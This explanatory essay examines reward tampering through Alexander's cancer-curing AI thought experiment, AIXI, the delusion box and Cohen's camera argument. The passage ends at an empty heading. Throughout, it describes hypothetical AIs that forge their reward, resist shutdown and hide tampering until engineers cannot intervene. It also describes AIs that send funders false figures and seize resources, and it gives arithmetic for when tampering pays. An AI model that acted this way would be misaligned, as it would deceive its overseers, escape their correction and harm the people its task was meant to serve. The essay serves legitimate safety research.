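# The AI that sets its own measure of success to the maximum: the cure-cancer thought experiment

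## The thought experiment and its terms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a system chooses actions, receives a numerical score called the reward, and learns to act in ways that raise it. Some physical process has to compute the reward, so a capable enough system might raise it by interfering with that process instead of doing the work the reward is supposed to measure. Researchers call this reward tampering. An older and looser name, wireheading, comes from experiments in which rats and people stimulated the reward areas of their own brains through electrodes.

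In his 2015 essay "No Time Like The Present For AI Safety Work", the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander illustrated the problem with an extreme example. An AI with the job of curing cancer gets into the part of itself that determines how much cancer it has cured, and sets the figure to the highest number its memory can represent. It then seeks more memory so that it can represent higher numbers. A superintelligence, meaning a mind far above the human level, could get that memory by taking over all the computing power in the world, or by turning things that are not computers, including human civilization, into computers.

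### What Alexander was arguing

Alexander's essay mainly argues that research on AI safety should start early. The argument rests on five premises: people will eventually create human-level AI; progress will continue far beyond that level; human existence will then depend on whether the AI's goals agree with ours; useful research is already possible; and it would be unwise to put it off. He gave each of the first three a probability above 95% and the last two around 50%. The LessWrong thread that reposted the essay for comment, *SSC Discussion No Time Like The Present For AI Safety Work*, describes the essay as an exploration of the last two premises.

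Alexander was answering the objection that safety work in 2015 would look as quaint as Alan Turing fighting computer crime in 1945 by locking up the punch cards. He replied that some problems affect whole categories of mind, so people can study them before anyone knows what future machines will look like. His three examples are wireheading, agents that anyone can manipulate with promises of enormous reward, and AIs that follow the letter of an instruction. As evidence of wireheading, he cites the electrode experiments, addictive drugs, and a half-remembered anecdote, whose source he could not find, about a program that raised its own fitness score. He thinks the main defence until now has been that most programs are too simple to reach their own reward function, and human reward centres are inaccessible inside the skull.

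His confidence varies from sentence to sentence. He writes without qualification that any mind that runs on reinforcement learning with a reward function "will have the same design flaw". He then says the cancer story is the end result "unless very deliberate steps are taken to prevent it". When he sums up, he says only that this "may be the natural course for a sufficiently intelligent reinforcement learner". The cautious version is the one worth testing. It describes a default, so a single example of a safe design, or of an AI that rewrote its score, would not settle whether it is true.

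Later in the essay he predicts that an AI as clever as a dog will not learn to hack its own reward mechanism, and that one at the human level might not either, so a design could work well at both levels and then fail abruptly above them. If he is right, good behaviour in weak systems is poor evidence that strong ones will behave well. He may also have put the threshold for reward hacking too high, which is unusually easy to check by observation.

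### Six claims

The story runs together six claims that could be true or false separately:

1. The agent pursues the reading of its measure, whatever happens to the thing that the measure is about.
2. Once it is capable enough, it can reach the measure and change it.
3. It prefers changing the reading to doing the task.
4. It sets the number to the maximum, and does not stop at some satisfactory value.
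5. It then wants more memory, to hold higher numbers, and takes over other matter to get it.
6. Only deliberate design prevents this.

Words such as "pursues" and "wants" describe which actions the system selects. Nothing in the argument depends on whether it feels anything.

Claim 3 follows from the two claims before it only if the agent expects to do better by tampering than by doing the task, after allowing for the drawbacks, including the chance that the engineers notice and switch it off. The step from claim 4 to claim 5 is larger than it appears in the story. A counter that stores whole numbers in *n* bits of memory can hold at most 2ⁿ − 1. With 64 bits that is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, far more than the number of people who have ever lived, and each additional bit roughly doubles it. An agent that has reached its counter's maximum will go on only if it cares about numbers that the counter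 cannot yet hold.

Most of the danger also comes from claim 5. An AI that stops after claim 4 is a failed product that displays an absurd figure and cures nobody, but so far in the story it has no use for anyone else's atoms.

### The counter and what it should count

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto describe the standard framework in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. An agent, the part of the system that decides, interacts with an environment, which is everything else. At each time step the agent receives a description of the environment's state and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward, always a single number, and finds itself in a new state. The rule by which it picks actions is its policy. Its aim is to make the expected total of future rewards as large as possible; in the simplest case that total is

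$$G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \dots + R_T,$$

where $T$ is the last time step. An agent of this kind will accept a low reward now for a larger sum later.

For the cancer AI, the state includes the patients, their tumours, the laboratories and the hospital records. The AI's actions might include ordering an experiment or proposing a drug. The reward function is the implemented procedure that turns information about the world into the reward number. In this example, it could be a program that reads the hospital records each month and returns the number of patients newly free of cancer. The measurement module consists of the sensors that feed the program, the program and the stored total.

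Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, split the reward in two. The observed reward is the number the agent actually receives. The intended reward is the number it would receive if the measure tracked what the designers want. In their notation,

$$\text{observed: } R_t = R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad \text{intended: } R^*_t = R(S_t;\Theta_*).$$

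$S_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, $\Theta_t$ is the reward function running at that step, and $\Theta_*$ is the one the designers intend. The subscript on $\Theta_t$ matters because the running function can change between steps, either because the designers update it or because the agent interferes with it. Suppose 400 patients recover in a month and the records are accurate, so both rewards are 400. If the AI then rewrites the program to return the largest 64-bit number, the observed reward jumps to 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The intended reward for that month is still 400, and in later months it falls towards zero once the AI stops looking for drugs.

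Sutton and Barto exclude such a rewrite by assumption. They place the reward computation outside the agent, even when it physically happens inside the same machine, because it defines the task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". The agent may still know exactly how the counter works, since the boundary between agent and environment limits only what it can control. Alexander's superintelligence violates this assumption because it can reprogram its reward centre as well as locate it. The assumption is harmless for a chess program, but it is a modelling convention and does not prevent a real computer from changing its own reward computation.

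### Tampering and other ways to an unearned score

The cancer AI could get a high count without curing cancer by tampering with the reward function, either by rewriting the counting program or by overwriting its stored total. Everitt and colleagues classify both as reward function tampering, along with interference with corrections, such as keeping the engineers from repairing a faulty counter. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) makes a finer distinction, between an agent that replaces the function, so that every state of the world earns the maximum, and one that replaces the reward signal itself. Alexander's wording fits either case. His example is close to the paper's, in which a cleaning agent finds the memory address that holds its reward and writes in the highest value.

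The AI could also leave the program alone and falsify its inputs, for instance by sending it forged records of recoveries. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. Unlike rewriting the program, forgery can't raise the score above the highest value the original program would return for any input. If the AI also uses the records to plan its work, forging them deprives it of some of the information it needs. Everitt and colleagues note that this weakens the incentive to forge, but not when the AI and its reward function have separate sources of information.

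An AI can exploit a loophole in a measure without interfering with it. Suppose the program counts every remission. The AI favours drugs that bring brief remissions followed by relapse, because a patient who goes into remission five times counts five times. The records are true and the program runs as written, but it rewards repeated remissions rather than cures.

Reward hacking covers all of these cases, because it means obtaining reward in any way the designers did not intend. Reward tampering covers the rewritten program and the forged records, but not the loophole. The distinction between tampering and gaming is not perfectly clear, since Everitt and colleagues also describe falsified inputs as a special kind of gaming, in which the agent fools the reward function. Majha and colleagues conjecture, without offering a proof, that wireheading and loophole-finding, which they call specification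 gaming, are the only ways an agent's goals can diverge from its designers'.

The distinction matters because the two problems need different remedies. A better rule, one that counts patients and ignores repeat remissions, closes the loophole but doesn't help if the AI can replace the rule. Locking the program is meant to prevent that replacement, but it leaves a bad rule in place. So an AI that exploits loopholes has not yet shown that it would rewrite its counter.

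Editing the counter is not always tampering. If the engineers ask the AI to fix a bug in the counting program, the same edit is maintenance. Everitt and colleagues point out that a standard description of agent and environment is not enough to tell the two apart. Someone also has to specify which part of the world is the reward function and which conditions the designers took for granted.

### The cancer story in which the count is true

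A year later, Alexander told a different story about cancer in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), which is easily confused with the first. In this one, the AI's only goal is to end cancer, and it judges each plan by how little cancer would remain, how quickly the plan would work, and how certain it is to work. Because medicines are slow and might not work, the AI breaks into a nuclear base, launches the missiles and kills everyone, which reduces the amount of cancer to zero.

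An accurate count would confirm the result, but the goal is wrong because it omits everything else that people value. In the 2015 story, the number is false and the tumours keep growing. People die in both stories. The AI in the 2015 story uses them as raw material for memory, while the AI in the other kills them because they carry the disease.

The two AIs differ on claim 1. The one with the missiles acts on cancer itself, so tampering with the counter would bring it no closer to its goal. The *Superintelligence FAQ* also lists, as a separate open research question, how to reinforce a machine stably when it might learn to maximise the reward signal directly instead of the states of the world that normally produce it.

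One variant in the *Superintelligence FAQ* falls in between. The programmer tells the AI to cure cancer in the way he wants. The AI then manipulates him into wanting a nuclear war, and starts one. Like the AI in the 2015 story, this AI has changed the standard for its own success, but here the standard was what the programmer wanted.

### Two meanings of "reinforcement learner"

Everitt and colleagues call any agent that optimises a reward signal a reinforcement learning agent. This definition fits a planner that uses a model of the world to predict the rewards from each course of action, then takes the course with the largest total. Suppose the best drug programme would cure a million patients a month, while rewriting the counter would make it show 1.8 × 10¹⁹ cures a month. If the planner scores its options by what the counter will read, and its model includes the counter's code and a feasible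 way to change it, it will choose the rewrite because that total is larger, so claim 1 is true by construction for such a planner.

The same name also covers a neural network that past reward has shaped. During training, the network tries actions, the counter returns a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's internal parameters to make actions that preceded high numbers more likely. The procedure doesn't require the network to predict the number or even represent it, and after training the engineers can disconnect the counter and the network will go on choosing actions as before. *Two Notions of a Goal*, an essay on LessWrong, distinguishes an agent whose training has ended, which chooses actions but no longer learns from reward, from a continual learner, such as a human being, which does both at once. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) describes two related roles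 for reward, which can define the task or guide the agent as it learns the task.

Whether a network with this history pursues reward depends on what training has produced. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. The cancer AI would qualify if it chose a maximal count with full wards over a count of zero with empty wards. An agent can meet this definition without explicitly representing reward. Turner later restricted the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly from the rewards received and don't build a model to predict consequences. Training with these methods may still produce a network that plans, including one that plans for a high score.

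Alexander's argument shifts from one meaning to the other. His evidence is about brains and an evolved program, which were shaped by past reward or selection, but his conclusion is about a machine that acts as a planner, working out where its reward centre is and reprogramming it. He partly notices the gap, because he wants researchers to study, among other questions, why a person can understand wireheading perfectly well and feel no compulsion to seek out an electrode.

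## The case that a capable reward maximiser seizes its own measurement

The argument is strongest for reinforcement learners that plan. Theorists usually start from AIXI, an idealised planner that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed in a series of papers and a 2005 book. AIXI has unlimited computing power and considers every environment that a computer program could generate. If it goes wrong, the likely cause is therefore the quantity it maximises, not a lack of intelligence.

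### AIXI

In each cycle $k$, up to a fixed last cycle $m$, AIXI takes an action $a_k$ and receives an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a reward $r_k$. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives a rule for choosing each action, which is easiest to read in two parts. The first part gives a weight to each complete history $h$. Such a history joins what has happened so far to one possible future, up to cycle $m$:

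$$w(h)=\sum_{q\ \text{that produces}\ h}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Each $q$ is a program that might be the environment. Given AIXI's actions, it outputs observations and rewards. It runs on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The sum covers all the programs that produce the history $h$, and each contributes $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. A program ten bits shorter than another counts about a thousand times as much, so AIXI favours simple explanations. AIXI learns by dropping programs that contradict what it has seen.

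The second part picks the action. With $x_i$ standing for the observation and reward of cycle $i$ together, it is

$$a_k=\underset{a}{\arg\max}\;\sum_{x_k}\;\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{x_{k+1}}\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{x_m}\,[\,r_k+r_{k+1}+\dots+r_m\,]\;w(h)$$

The square bracket adds up the rewards from the present cycle through the final one. To the left of the bracket, each $\sum$ averages over what AIXI might observe next, and each $\max$ picks the best action at that point. They alternate because AIXI will see the result of one action before it chooses another. The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the first action of the best plan.

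No computer can run this rule exactly. AIXI is only limit-computable, which means a program could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but could never detect that the guesses had settled. Programmers have built rough approximations. Hutter reports that one learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without receiving the rules.

The square bracket is the part of the formula that matters for tampering, because it contains the observed reward. The intended reward appears nowhere in the formula. If AIXI ran the cancer programme and assigned both plans the same chance of working, it would rank a forged maximum above a million real cures a month, because the forged total makes the bracket larger and no other term measures how many patients are cured.

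Hutter initially doubted this conclusion. In the same article he asks whether AIXI would "take drugs", meaning hack its reward system. He answers "likely no", because the agent would die and so collect little reward in the long run, though he also points to work that reached a different answer. Ten years later he co-authored a paper arguing that advanced agents would tamper. His early reasoning is compatible with AIXI finding a forged reward attractive, because it relies only on forging losing the agent more reward than it gains, which depends on the amounts involved.

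### When tampering pays

Suppose the reward can never exceed 1 a step, and honest work yields 0.6. Tampering takes two steps, during which the agent earns nothing, and then yields 1 at every later step. Over $m$ steps, honest work brings $0.6m$ and tampering brings $m-2$. Tampering wins when

$$m-2>0.6m,\quad\text{that is, when } m>5.$$

The two plans tie at five steps, when each earns a total reward of 3. An agent that looks four steps ahead keeps working, since working earns 2.4 and tampering earns 2. An agent that looks 100 steps ahead tampers, since that earns 98 instead of 60. Many reinforcement learners have no fixed last step and instead use a discount factor, a number $\gamma$ below 1 by which they multiply a reward once for each step of delay. With the same payoffs, such an agent tampers when $\gamma^2>0.6$, or $\gamma$ is above about 0.77.

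The attempt might also fail. Suppose it succeeds with probability $q$, and otherwise the engineers switch the agent off and it gets nothing. Tampering then has the higher expected reward when $q(m-2)>0.6m$. The threshold for $q$ is 60/98, or about 0.61, over 100 steps and 0.75 over ten. This threshold never drops below 0.6, however long the agent plans for.

A weaker agent with a 30% chance of tampering successfully expects 29.4 from tampering and 60 from work, so it works. A more capable agent with a 70% chance expects 68.6 from tampering, so it tampers. Both agents have the same goal. Engineers who watched the weaker one would see only honest work and could easily conclude that the design was safe. This fits Alexander's prediction that a design could behave well up to the human level and then fail abruptly.

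Greater capability can also weaken the incentive to tamper, because a more capable agent gets more reward from honest work. If honest work yields 0.95 of the maximum reward at each step, tampering needs a 97% chance of success to be worthwhile over 100 steps. This protection depends on the honest reward being close to the maximum. In the cancer story it is far below, since honest work produces a million cures a month and the counter can be set to 1.8 × 10¹⁹. With the same two-month delay and a horizon of 100 months, tampering is the better choice if its chance of success is greater than about one in 18 trillion.

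The result also depends on what happens after a failed attempt. If the engineers merely repair the counter and put the agent back to work, the agent loses only the two steps, and the threshold falls from 61% to about 3%. An agent that expects this will try much earlier, with much poorer odds.

A simple proof underlies all these cases. An agent that always chooses the plan with the highest expected total of observed reward will tamper if some plan that includes tampering has a higher expected total than every plan that does not. This follows from the definition of the agent, and it covers AIXI and any less powerful planner of the same kind. It does not cover a trained network that chooses its actions on some other basis, and whether training by reward produces planners that maximise observed reward is a separate question. For agents that fit the definition, the open questions are whether some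 way of tampering would yield more reward than not tampering, and whether the agent would recognise it.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau study what happens when tampering is easy. They place a device called the delusion box between the agent and the world, where it transforms each observation before the agent receives it. The box initially passes observations through unchanged, but at each step the agent chooses both an ordinary action on the world and a program for the box to run. The world cannot read or interfere with that program.

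The box stands for any shortcut by which an agent could control its own inputs, including reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward. Unlike real tampering, using the box takes no effort and always works. This simplification isolates claim 3, that the agent prefers changing the reading to doing the task.

Ring and Orseau compare four agents. All four plan the way AIXI does, and they differ only in what earns them utility and how they weigh the future.

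The reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation. It can program the box to report 1 for ever. It may not be certain that the box exists, so let $P$ be the probability it assigns to that, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects from honest behaviour in a world with a box. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$, even if honest behaviour would earn a perfect 1 in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box no later than when

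$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

For $\bar r=0.6$ this gives about 0.71, which is higher than the 0.6 from the previous calculation because the formula assumes such a high reward for honest behaviour in worlds without a box. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) restates the inequality and points out that the reasoning is not specific to AIXI.

The goal-seeking agent earns its utility once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value. It also uses the box, because it can have the box display the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. Suppose honest work would take 20 steps and the forged sequence takes three. By Ring and Orseau's inequality, the agent forges once it puts the probability of a box above $2^{-17}$, or one in 131,072. Having a goal instead of a reward does not stop this agent from forging, because its goal is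 a condition on what it observes. The case that an agent would refuse to tamper depends on its goal being about the state of the world itself.

The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next input. The real world is complicated and causes errors, so the agent sets the box to output something trivially predictable.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. It tries to rule out as many candidate programs for its environment as it can, and it learns nothing about the world behind the box from a sequence it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a generally intelligent machine. That seems a poor choice for anyone who wants cancer cured, because the agent would have reason to study tumours but its utility function wouldn't reward removing them.

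The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents that use the box have to replace what they observe, so they can no longer see their real environment. The reinforcement-learning agent can forge its reward and leave the rest of the observation alone. Ring and Orseau compare its use of the box to human drug use, except that the agent keeps its ability to reason and to receive information. This weakens Hutter's early answer, which relied on the agent ruining itself.

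Later work uses the same structure in simpler settings. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a chess judge issues 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise, but the agent sees this number only after a "self-delusion function" has acted on it. An agent that has altered its reward sensor can lose the game and still observe a 1. *AIXIjs* (2017), John Aslanides's software demonstration of agents in this family, comes closest to Alexander's picture. In a simple grid world, one tile lets the agent modify its own sensors so that every later reward becomes the largest whole number that JavaScript handles safely, about 10¹⁶. Aslanides calls taking this option rational "almost by definition" for an agent that maximises reward. The demonstration illustrates the proof above but adds no independent evidence for it, because he built in the opportunity and made its reward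 overwhelmingly large.

### From maximum reward to survival

Up to this point, nothing can harm the agents. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau put each agent's code inside the environment, which can read it and change it. They also introduce a survival agent, whose only goal is to keep its original code. It scores 1 at every step when it still has that code and 0 when it does not.

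They then show that the reward maximiser can turn into this survival agent under two simplifying conditions. First, the environment can replace the maximiser's code with only one other program, a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box give a reward of 0. Second, the maximiser still sees the true state of affairs alongside its forged reward. The maximiser programs the box to give 1 for as long as its code is intact, so the reward is 1 exactly when the code is intact. The survival agent is scored the same way, and the two agents look equally far ahead, so their best plans are the same.

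By this argument, curing patients no longer affects any of the cancer AI's decisions, because the counter shows the maximum whether they live or die. Hospital records and laboratory news are useful to the AI only as information about threats to its code or its control of the counter. An engineer who wants to restore the original program is now a danger to its reward, even though it never had a goal concerning engineers. How far it would go to secure the counter, and whether it would want more memory, depend on assumptions about its reward and time horizon.

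This result is weaker than the one about using the box. Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", and do not claim to have proved them all as theorems. The equivalence with the survival agent holds for an optimal agent that already knows its environment. They say it is reasonable to expect a learning agent to eventually behave similarly. They also think the lesson extends to real reinforcement learners under "reasonable circumstances", which is plausible but a judgement.

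An agent may be able to survive without aggression. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent with a delusion box might find safety by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. They also show that a survival agent can become permanently timid. If it comes to believe that an action will delete its code for one step, it may never try that action again, even if the action has become harmless.

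AIXI has a further limitation as a model of a physical machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI is more powerful than any environment it considers, so it cannot represent a world that contains another AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter's *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out to formalise how AIXI fails as a model of an agent inside its own world, and to prove that these failures occur. AIXI is therefore an awkward model for a machine that reasons about its own code. Ring and Orseau partly avoid the difficulty, because their box sits outside the agent and an external device executes the agent's code. The basic tampering result doesn't require full self-knowledge, but the agent's model must cover the channel through which the reward arrives, which can be as ordinary as a camera and a cable.

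### One number and two hypotheses

Ring and Orseau assume that their agent has already explored enough to believe that a delusion box probably exists. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, explain how an agent could form such a belief by itself. In the abstract, they describe an idealised agent that learns about its goal from its observations, and conclude that "it can never disambiguate the message from the referent". The message is the reward signal, and the referent is whatever the designers meant it to indicate.

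The main example begins with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which measures with perfect accuracy how good the world is. A camera films the display, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The example deliberately leaves out the usual worry that designers will measure the wrong thing. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen says he dislikes the term "specification gaming" because it suggests that a more careful specification would solve the problem. In the magic box example, the specification is perfect, but a physical system still has to carry the number to the agent.

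The agent has to work out how its actions affect its reward, and two hypotheses fit everything it has seen:

- The reward equals the number that the box displays.
- The reward equals the number that the camera sees.

Cohen calls the first model distal and the second proximal, because the camera is closer to the agent's own computation. If nobody has ever blocked the camera, the two numbers have always been equal, so the agent cannot use past observations to determine which model is true. To maximise its reward, the agent has to improve the world if the distal model is true, but only has to control what is in front of the lens if the proximal model is true.

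The agent can run a simple experiment to find out whether its reward is the number on the box or the number its camera sees. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter describe the agent putting a piece of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. It then receives the number on the paper as its reward. This rules out the box hypothesis, so the agent starts maximising what the camera sees. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives another example, in which an agent that is rewarded when its camera detects a smile glues a photograph of a smiling person over the lens.

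The agent's reward is whatever number arrives, so any test in which the display and the signal differ, including this one, will show that reward follows the signal. The designers could object that the paper was not what they intended, but the agent would learn of their objection only through another signal.

One of the podcast's hosts suggests sending such a signal. The designers could put paper in front of the camera a few times during training and tell the agent that this is not the real reward. Cohen replies that if they told it by pressing a button, the agent could keep the camera hypothesis by amending it slightly, so that the reward equals what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. He grants that enough moves of this kind might make the hypothesis too complicated for the agent to consider, and he would like to see researchers try.

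### The assumptions

In the interview Cohen names six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a human would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it recognises when information is worth its cost.
3. It does not start out with an overwhelming bias towards the box hypothesis.
4. Experiments are cheap compared with the reward at stake.
5. Its range of actions is rich enough for some plan to give it lasting control over its reward.
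6. A sufficiently advanced agent will beat a weaker opponent in any contest that it is possible to win.

Assumptions 1 to 4 lead to the experiment with the paper and the switch to the camera hypothesis. The danger to people comes from assumptions 5 and 6. Cohen and Hutter argue that a camera can always be made a little safer from asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans, so the agent would compete with humanity for every unit of usable energy.

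The earlier numbers show how assumptions 2 to 4 work together. Suppose honest work yields 0.6 a step, the test takes one step without reward, and tampering takes two more, after which each step yields 1. If the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability $p$, testing it is worthwhile when the agent plans for more than about $1.5/p+6$ steps. That is 156 steps at a probability of 1%, and 1.5 billion steps at one in a billion. Cohen similarly argues that an agent should not bother to test if it thinks one hypothesis is a billion times likelier than the other and cares only about its next five rewards.

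The argument fails most simply for agents with short horizons. Cohen agrees that an agent that cares only about its next few rewards should not behave as the paper describes, because an experiment would take up too much of the time it cares about. He has also designed an agent that violates assumption 2, but he says he had to do so on purpose, and he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy the assumption.

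The podcast's hosts raised an objection to Assumption 5 that closely fits Alexander's story. An agent clever enough to defend a camera against comets could surely edit its own memory, which looks much easier. Cohen does not rule this out, but he argues that an agent that only edits its memory can expect somebody to notice and shut it down the next day, so the edit increases its long-run reward only if it can also prevent the shutdown. On this view, Alexander's AI would wait to rewrite its counter until it could keep the engineers out, even if it had already found the right memory address. For the same reason, Cohen doubts that moderately advanced agents would attempt a smaller version of the catastrophe. This is the threshold in $q$ again, with a severe penalty for failure. His doubt depends on that severity, because an agent that expects mild consequences could tamper well before it could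 win a fight.

Assumption 6 might fail if other AIs act as guards. Cohen answers that a guard advanced enough to matter would itself prefer to control its own reward. The stronger agent could offer every guard its maximum reward for ever, and none would have a reason to refuse. This answer assumes that the guards maximise their observed reward, which is the premise that critics of the whole argument dispute. Guards that pursue something else might place no value on the offer.

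Assumption 3 fails for a chess program, as Cohen says. "I get reward when I win" is a much simpler hypothesis than one involving planet Earth, a computer that simulates a chess game, and some way to interfere with it, so the program would spend no time on the complicated alternative. But an agent that does useful work among people and computers already needs a detailed model of cameras and networks, so the hypothesis that its reward depends on the camera adds very little complexity. In AIXI's terms, if the camera hypothesis takes seven more bits to write than the box hypothesis, it starts with 1/128 of the box hypothesis's weight, and an agent with a long horizon would test it. If it takes 30 more bits, it starts with about a billionth. Nobody has measured this gap for a real AI system, and it would probably differ between systems.

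Most of the criticism is about assumption 1, which concerns the origin of the reward and which Cohen uses to argue that the agent will deliberately pursue reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* disputes that step for networks trained with model-free methods. The podcast's hosts explain the objection with dog breeding. A breeder who always picks the best performer in a litter may end up with excellent dogs, although no dog ever learns that selection is happening. Similarly, evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but most people do not treat that as their aim.

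Cohen responds by asking whether a system could become far better than any person at maximising reward without trying to. He also imagines an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another. To do well, it must find out during each game what counts as success, so it has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. That observation reaches it through a physical channel that it can interfere with. He considers evolution a slow optimiser that learns only from what has already happened. It has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks, whereas a training algorithm with a model of the world could test a policy against situations that have not yet occurred.

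The video-game answer shows that a capable agent will often have to read a score, but not that it will still value the score after forging it. A player whose aim is to play well also watches the score, and would regard a forged one as useless. In Cohen's framework, such a player has an enormous bias towards the belief that reward comes from playing well, so assumption 3 fails. He says that "it believes reward comes from winning at chess" and "it just wants to win at chess" describe the same agent. The dispute is therefore partly about vocabulary. The substantive question is how often training produces a bias that strong in an agent that fully understands how its score reaches it.

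## The case that an agent with a goal in the world would refuse

Many AI theorists expect that a capable AI with a goal in the world would have no reason to forge its count. On their view, an agent judges every plan by the goal it has now, including plans to change itself. An AI that wants people to be free of cancer can predict that rewriting its counter will cure nobody, so it leaves the counter alone. It also has a reason to protect the counter from others, because it needs accurate figures to learn which treatments work.

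### Counterfeit utility

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to preserve their goals unless their designers explicitly counteract this tendency, one of several he called drives. An agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self still pursues it, so it has a reason to reject changes that would make it pursue something else.

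His example is a chess machine whose utility function, the rule it uses to value outcomes, is the number of games it will win. The machine keeps a count of its wins in memory and could simply increase it. In a survey of the problem, *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy (2014) quotes Omohundro's account of how the machine would decide. It models a variant of itself that increases the counter and predicts that this variant would spend its time on the counter instead of playing chess. The plan therefore scores badly, and the machine will work hard to prevent any such change.

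The argument depends on what the utility function refers to. In the transcript of a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro says that a machine built to maximize the register that counts its wins would not need to play, because it could just increment the register.

The same is true of the cancer AI. Suppose it can cure a million patients a month for 100 months, and rewriting the counter takes two months. An AI that values cures expects 100 million cures if it works throughout, 98 million if it rewrites the counter and goes back to work, and none if it rewrites the counter and stops. Tampering is the worse plan even if it is certain to succeed and nobody would notice. Greater capability can make tampering worthwhile for a reward maximiser, but not for this AI.

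Tomasik (2014) suggests that many agents will avoid wireheading, either because they are too dumb to know how to do it or because they are smart enough to see that it would set back their current goals. He calls the argument speculative. If it is right, the risky agents are those in between, which can find their measure of success but can't foresee what changing it would do. Alexander predicted nearly the reverse, that designs would work well up to the human level and fail above it.

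An AI that refuses to fool itself might still fool other people. If a higher count would persuade funders to pay for more research, an AI that wants cures has a reason to send them a forged figure and keep the true one for itself. It would also be hard to switch off. Omohundro expects even a chess robot to resist being unplugged, since it can't win games while off.

Omohundro also lists three exceptions to goal preservation in the talk. A utility function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for the time its stored utility function equals zero. Storing the function might take so much memory that the agent deletes parts it never expects to use. An agent in a conflict might give itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and reveal that desire to deter its opponent. He considers the first two remote possibilities and finds the third more interesting.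 None of the three gives the cancer AI a reason to set its own counter to the maximum.

### Scoring the patients instead of the records

No agent can observe the world directly, so its utility function has to rely on evidence. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent used the delusion box because its goal depended only on its observations. An agent can avoid this if it also considers its own actions when interpreting its observations.

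*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) makes this point about sensors in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. If the agent tampers with a sensor, its history of actions and observations will contain evidence of the tampering. A properly designed utility function will then treat the sensor's later readings as unreliable, so the agent gains nothing by planning to tamper.

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard describes a two-step calculation that has this effect. The agent first infers a model $M$ of the world from its history $h$, which contains both its actions and its observations. It then computes utility from the states of the world in that model:

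$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,M)\,u_M(h,z)$$

Each $z$ is one way the hidden part of the world might have developed. The formula weights the utility of each possibility by its probability given everything the agent has done and seen.

Suppose the cancer AI's model gives a patient a 30% chance of being free of cancer, and a genuine clear scan would raise this to 90%. If the AI forged a clear scan, the scan would be clear whether or not the patient had cancer. The model would therefore leave the chance at 30%, and the forgery would add nothing to the AI's utility.

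Hibbard tests the idea in a toy world. A hidden variable, either true or false, keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new random value. At each step the agent tries to predict the next value, earning 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The agent normally sees the variable, but it can use a simple delusion box to replace what it sees with a value it chooses.

If the agent keeps watching, it predicts correctly on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, so it averages

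$$\frac{3+0.5}{4}=0.875.$$

If the agent leaves the box on, it loses track of the variable and its score falls to 0.5, so it declines the box. An agent that earned utility for predicting its *observation* would use the box, because it could make the box display whatever it had predicted and score 1 every time.

During training, Hibbard's agent learns that the variable exists by covering its view for a step or two. When it uncovers the view, the old value returns, so something outside the agent must have stored it. Cohen's agent runs a similar test with a piece of paper, but Hibbard's agent learns from its test that the world continues behind the false image. Each agent's next action depends on whether its utility comes from the signal or from the world.

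Hibbard gives two examples but doesn't prove that a broad class of agents will avoid deluding themselves. In both examples, the agent's actions don't change the hidden variables, so it only has to predict the world, not improve it. He also points out that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need to observe anything, so it would lose nothing by using the box. This last problem is smaller for the cancer AI, which would still need real data because patients and tumours are hard to predict.

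### Which utility function scores the future?

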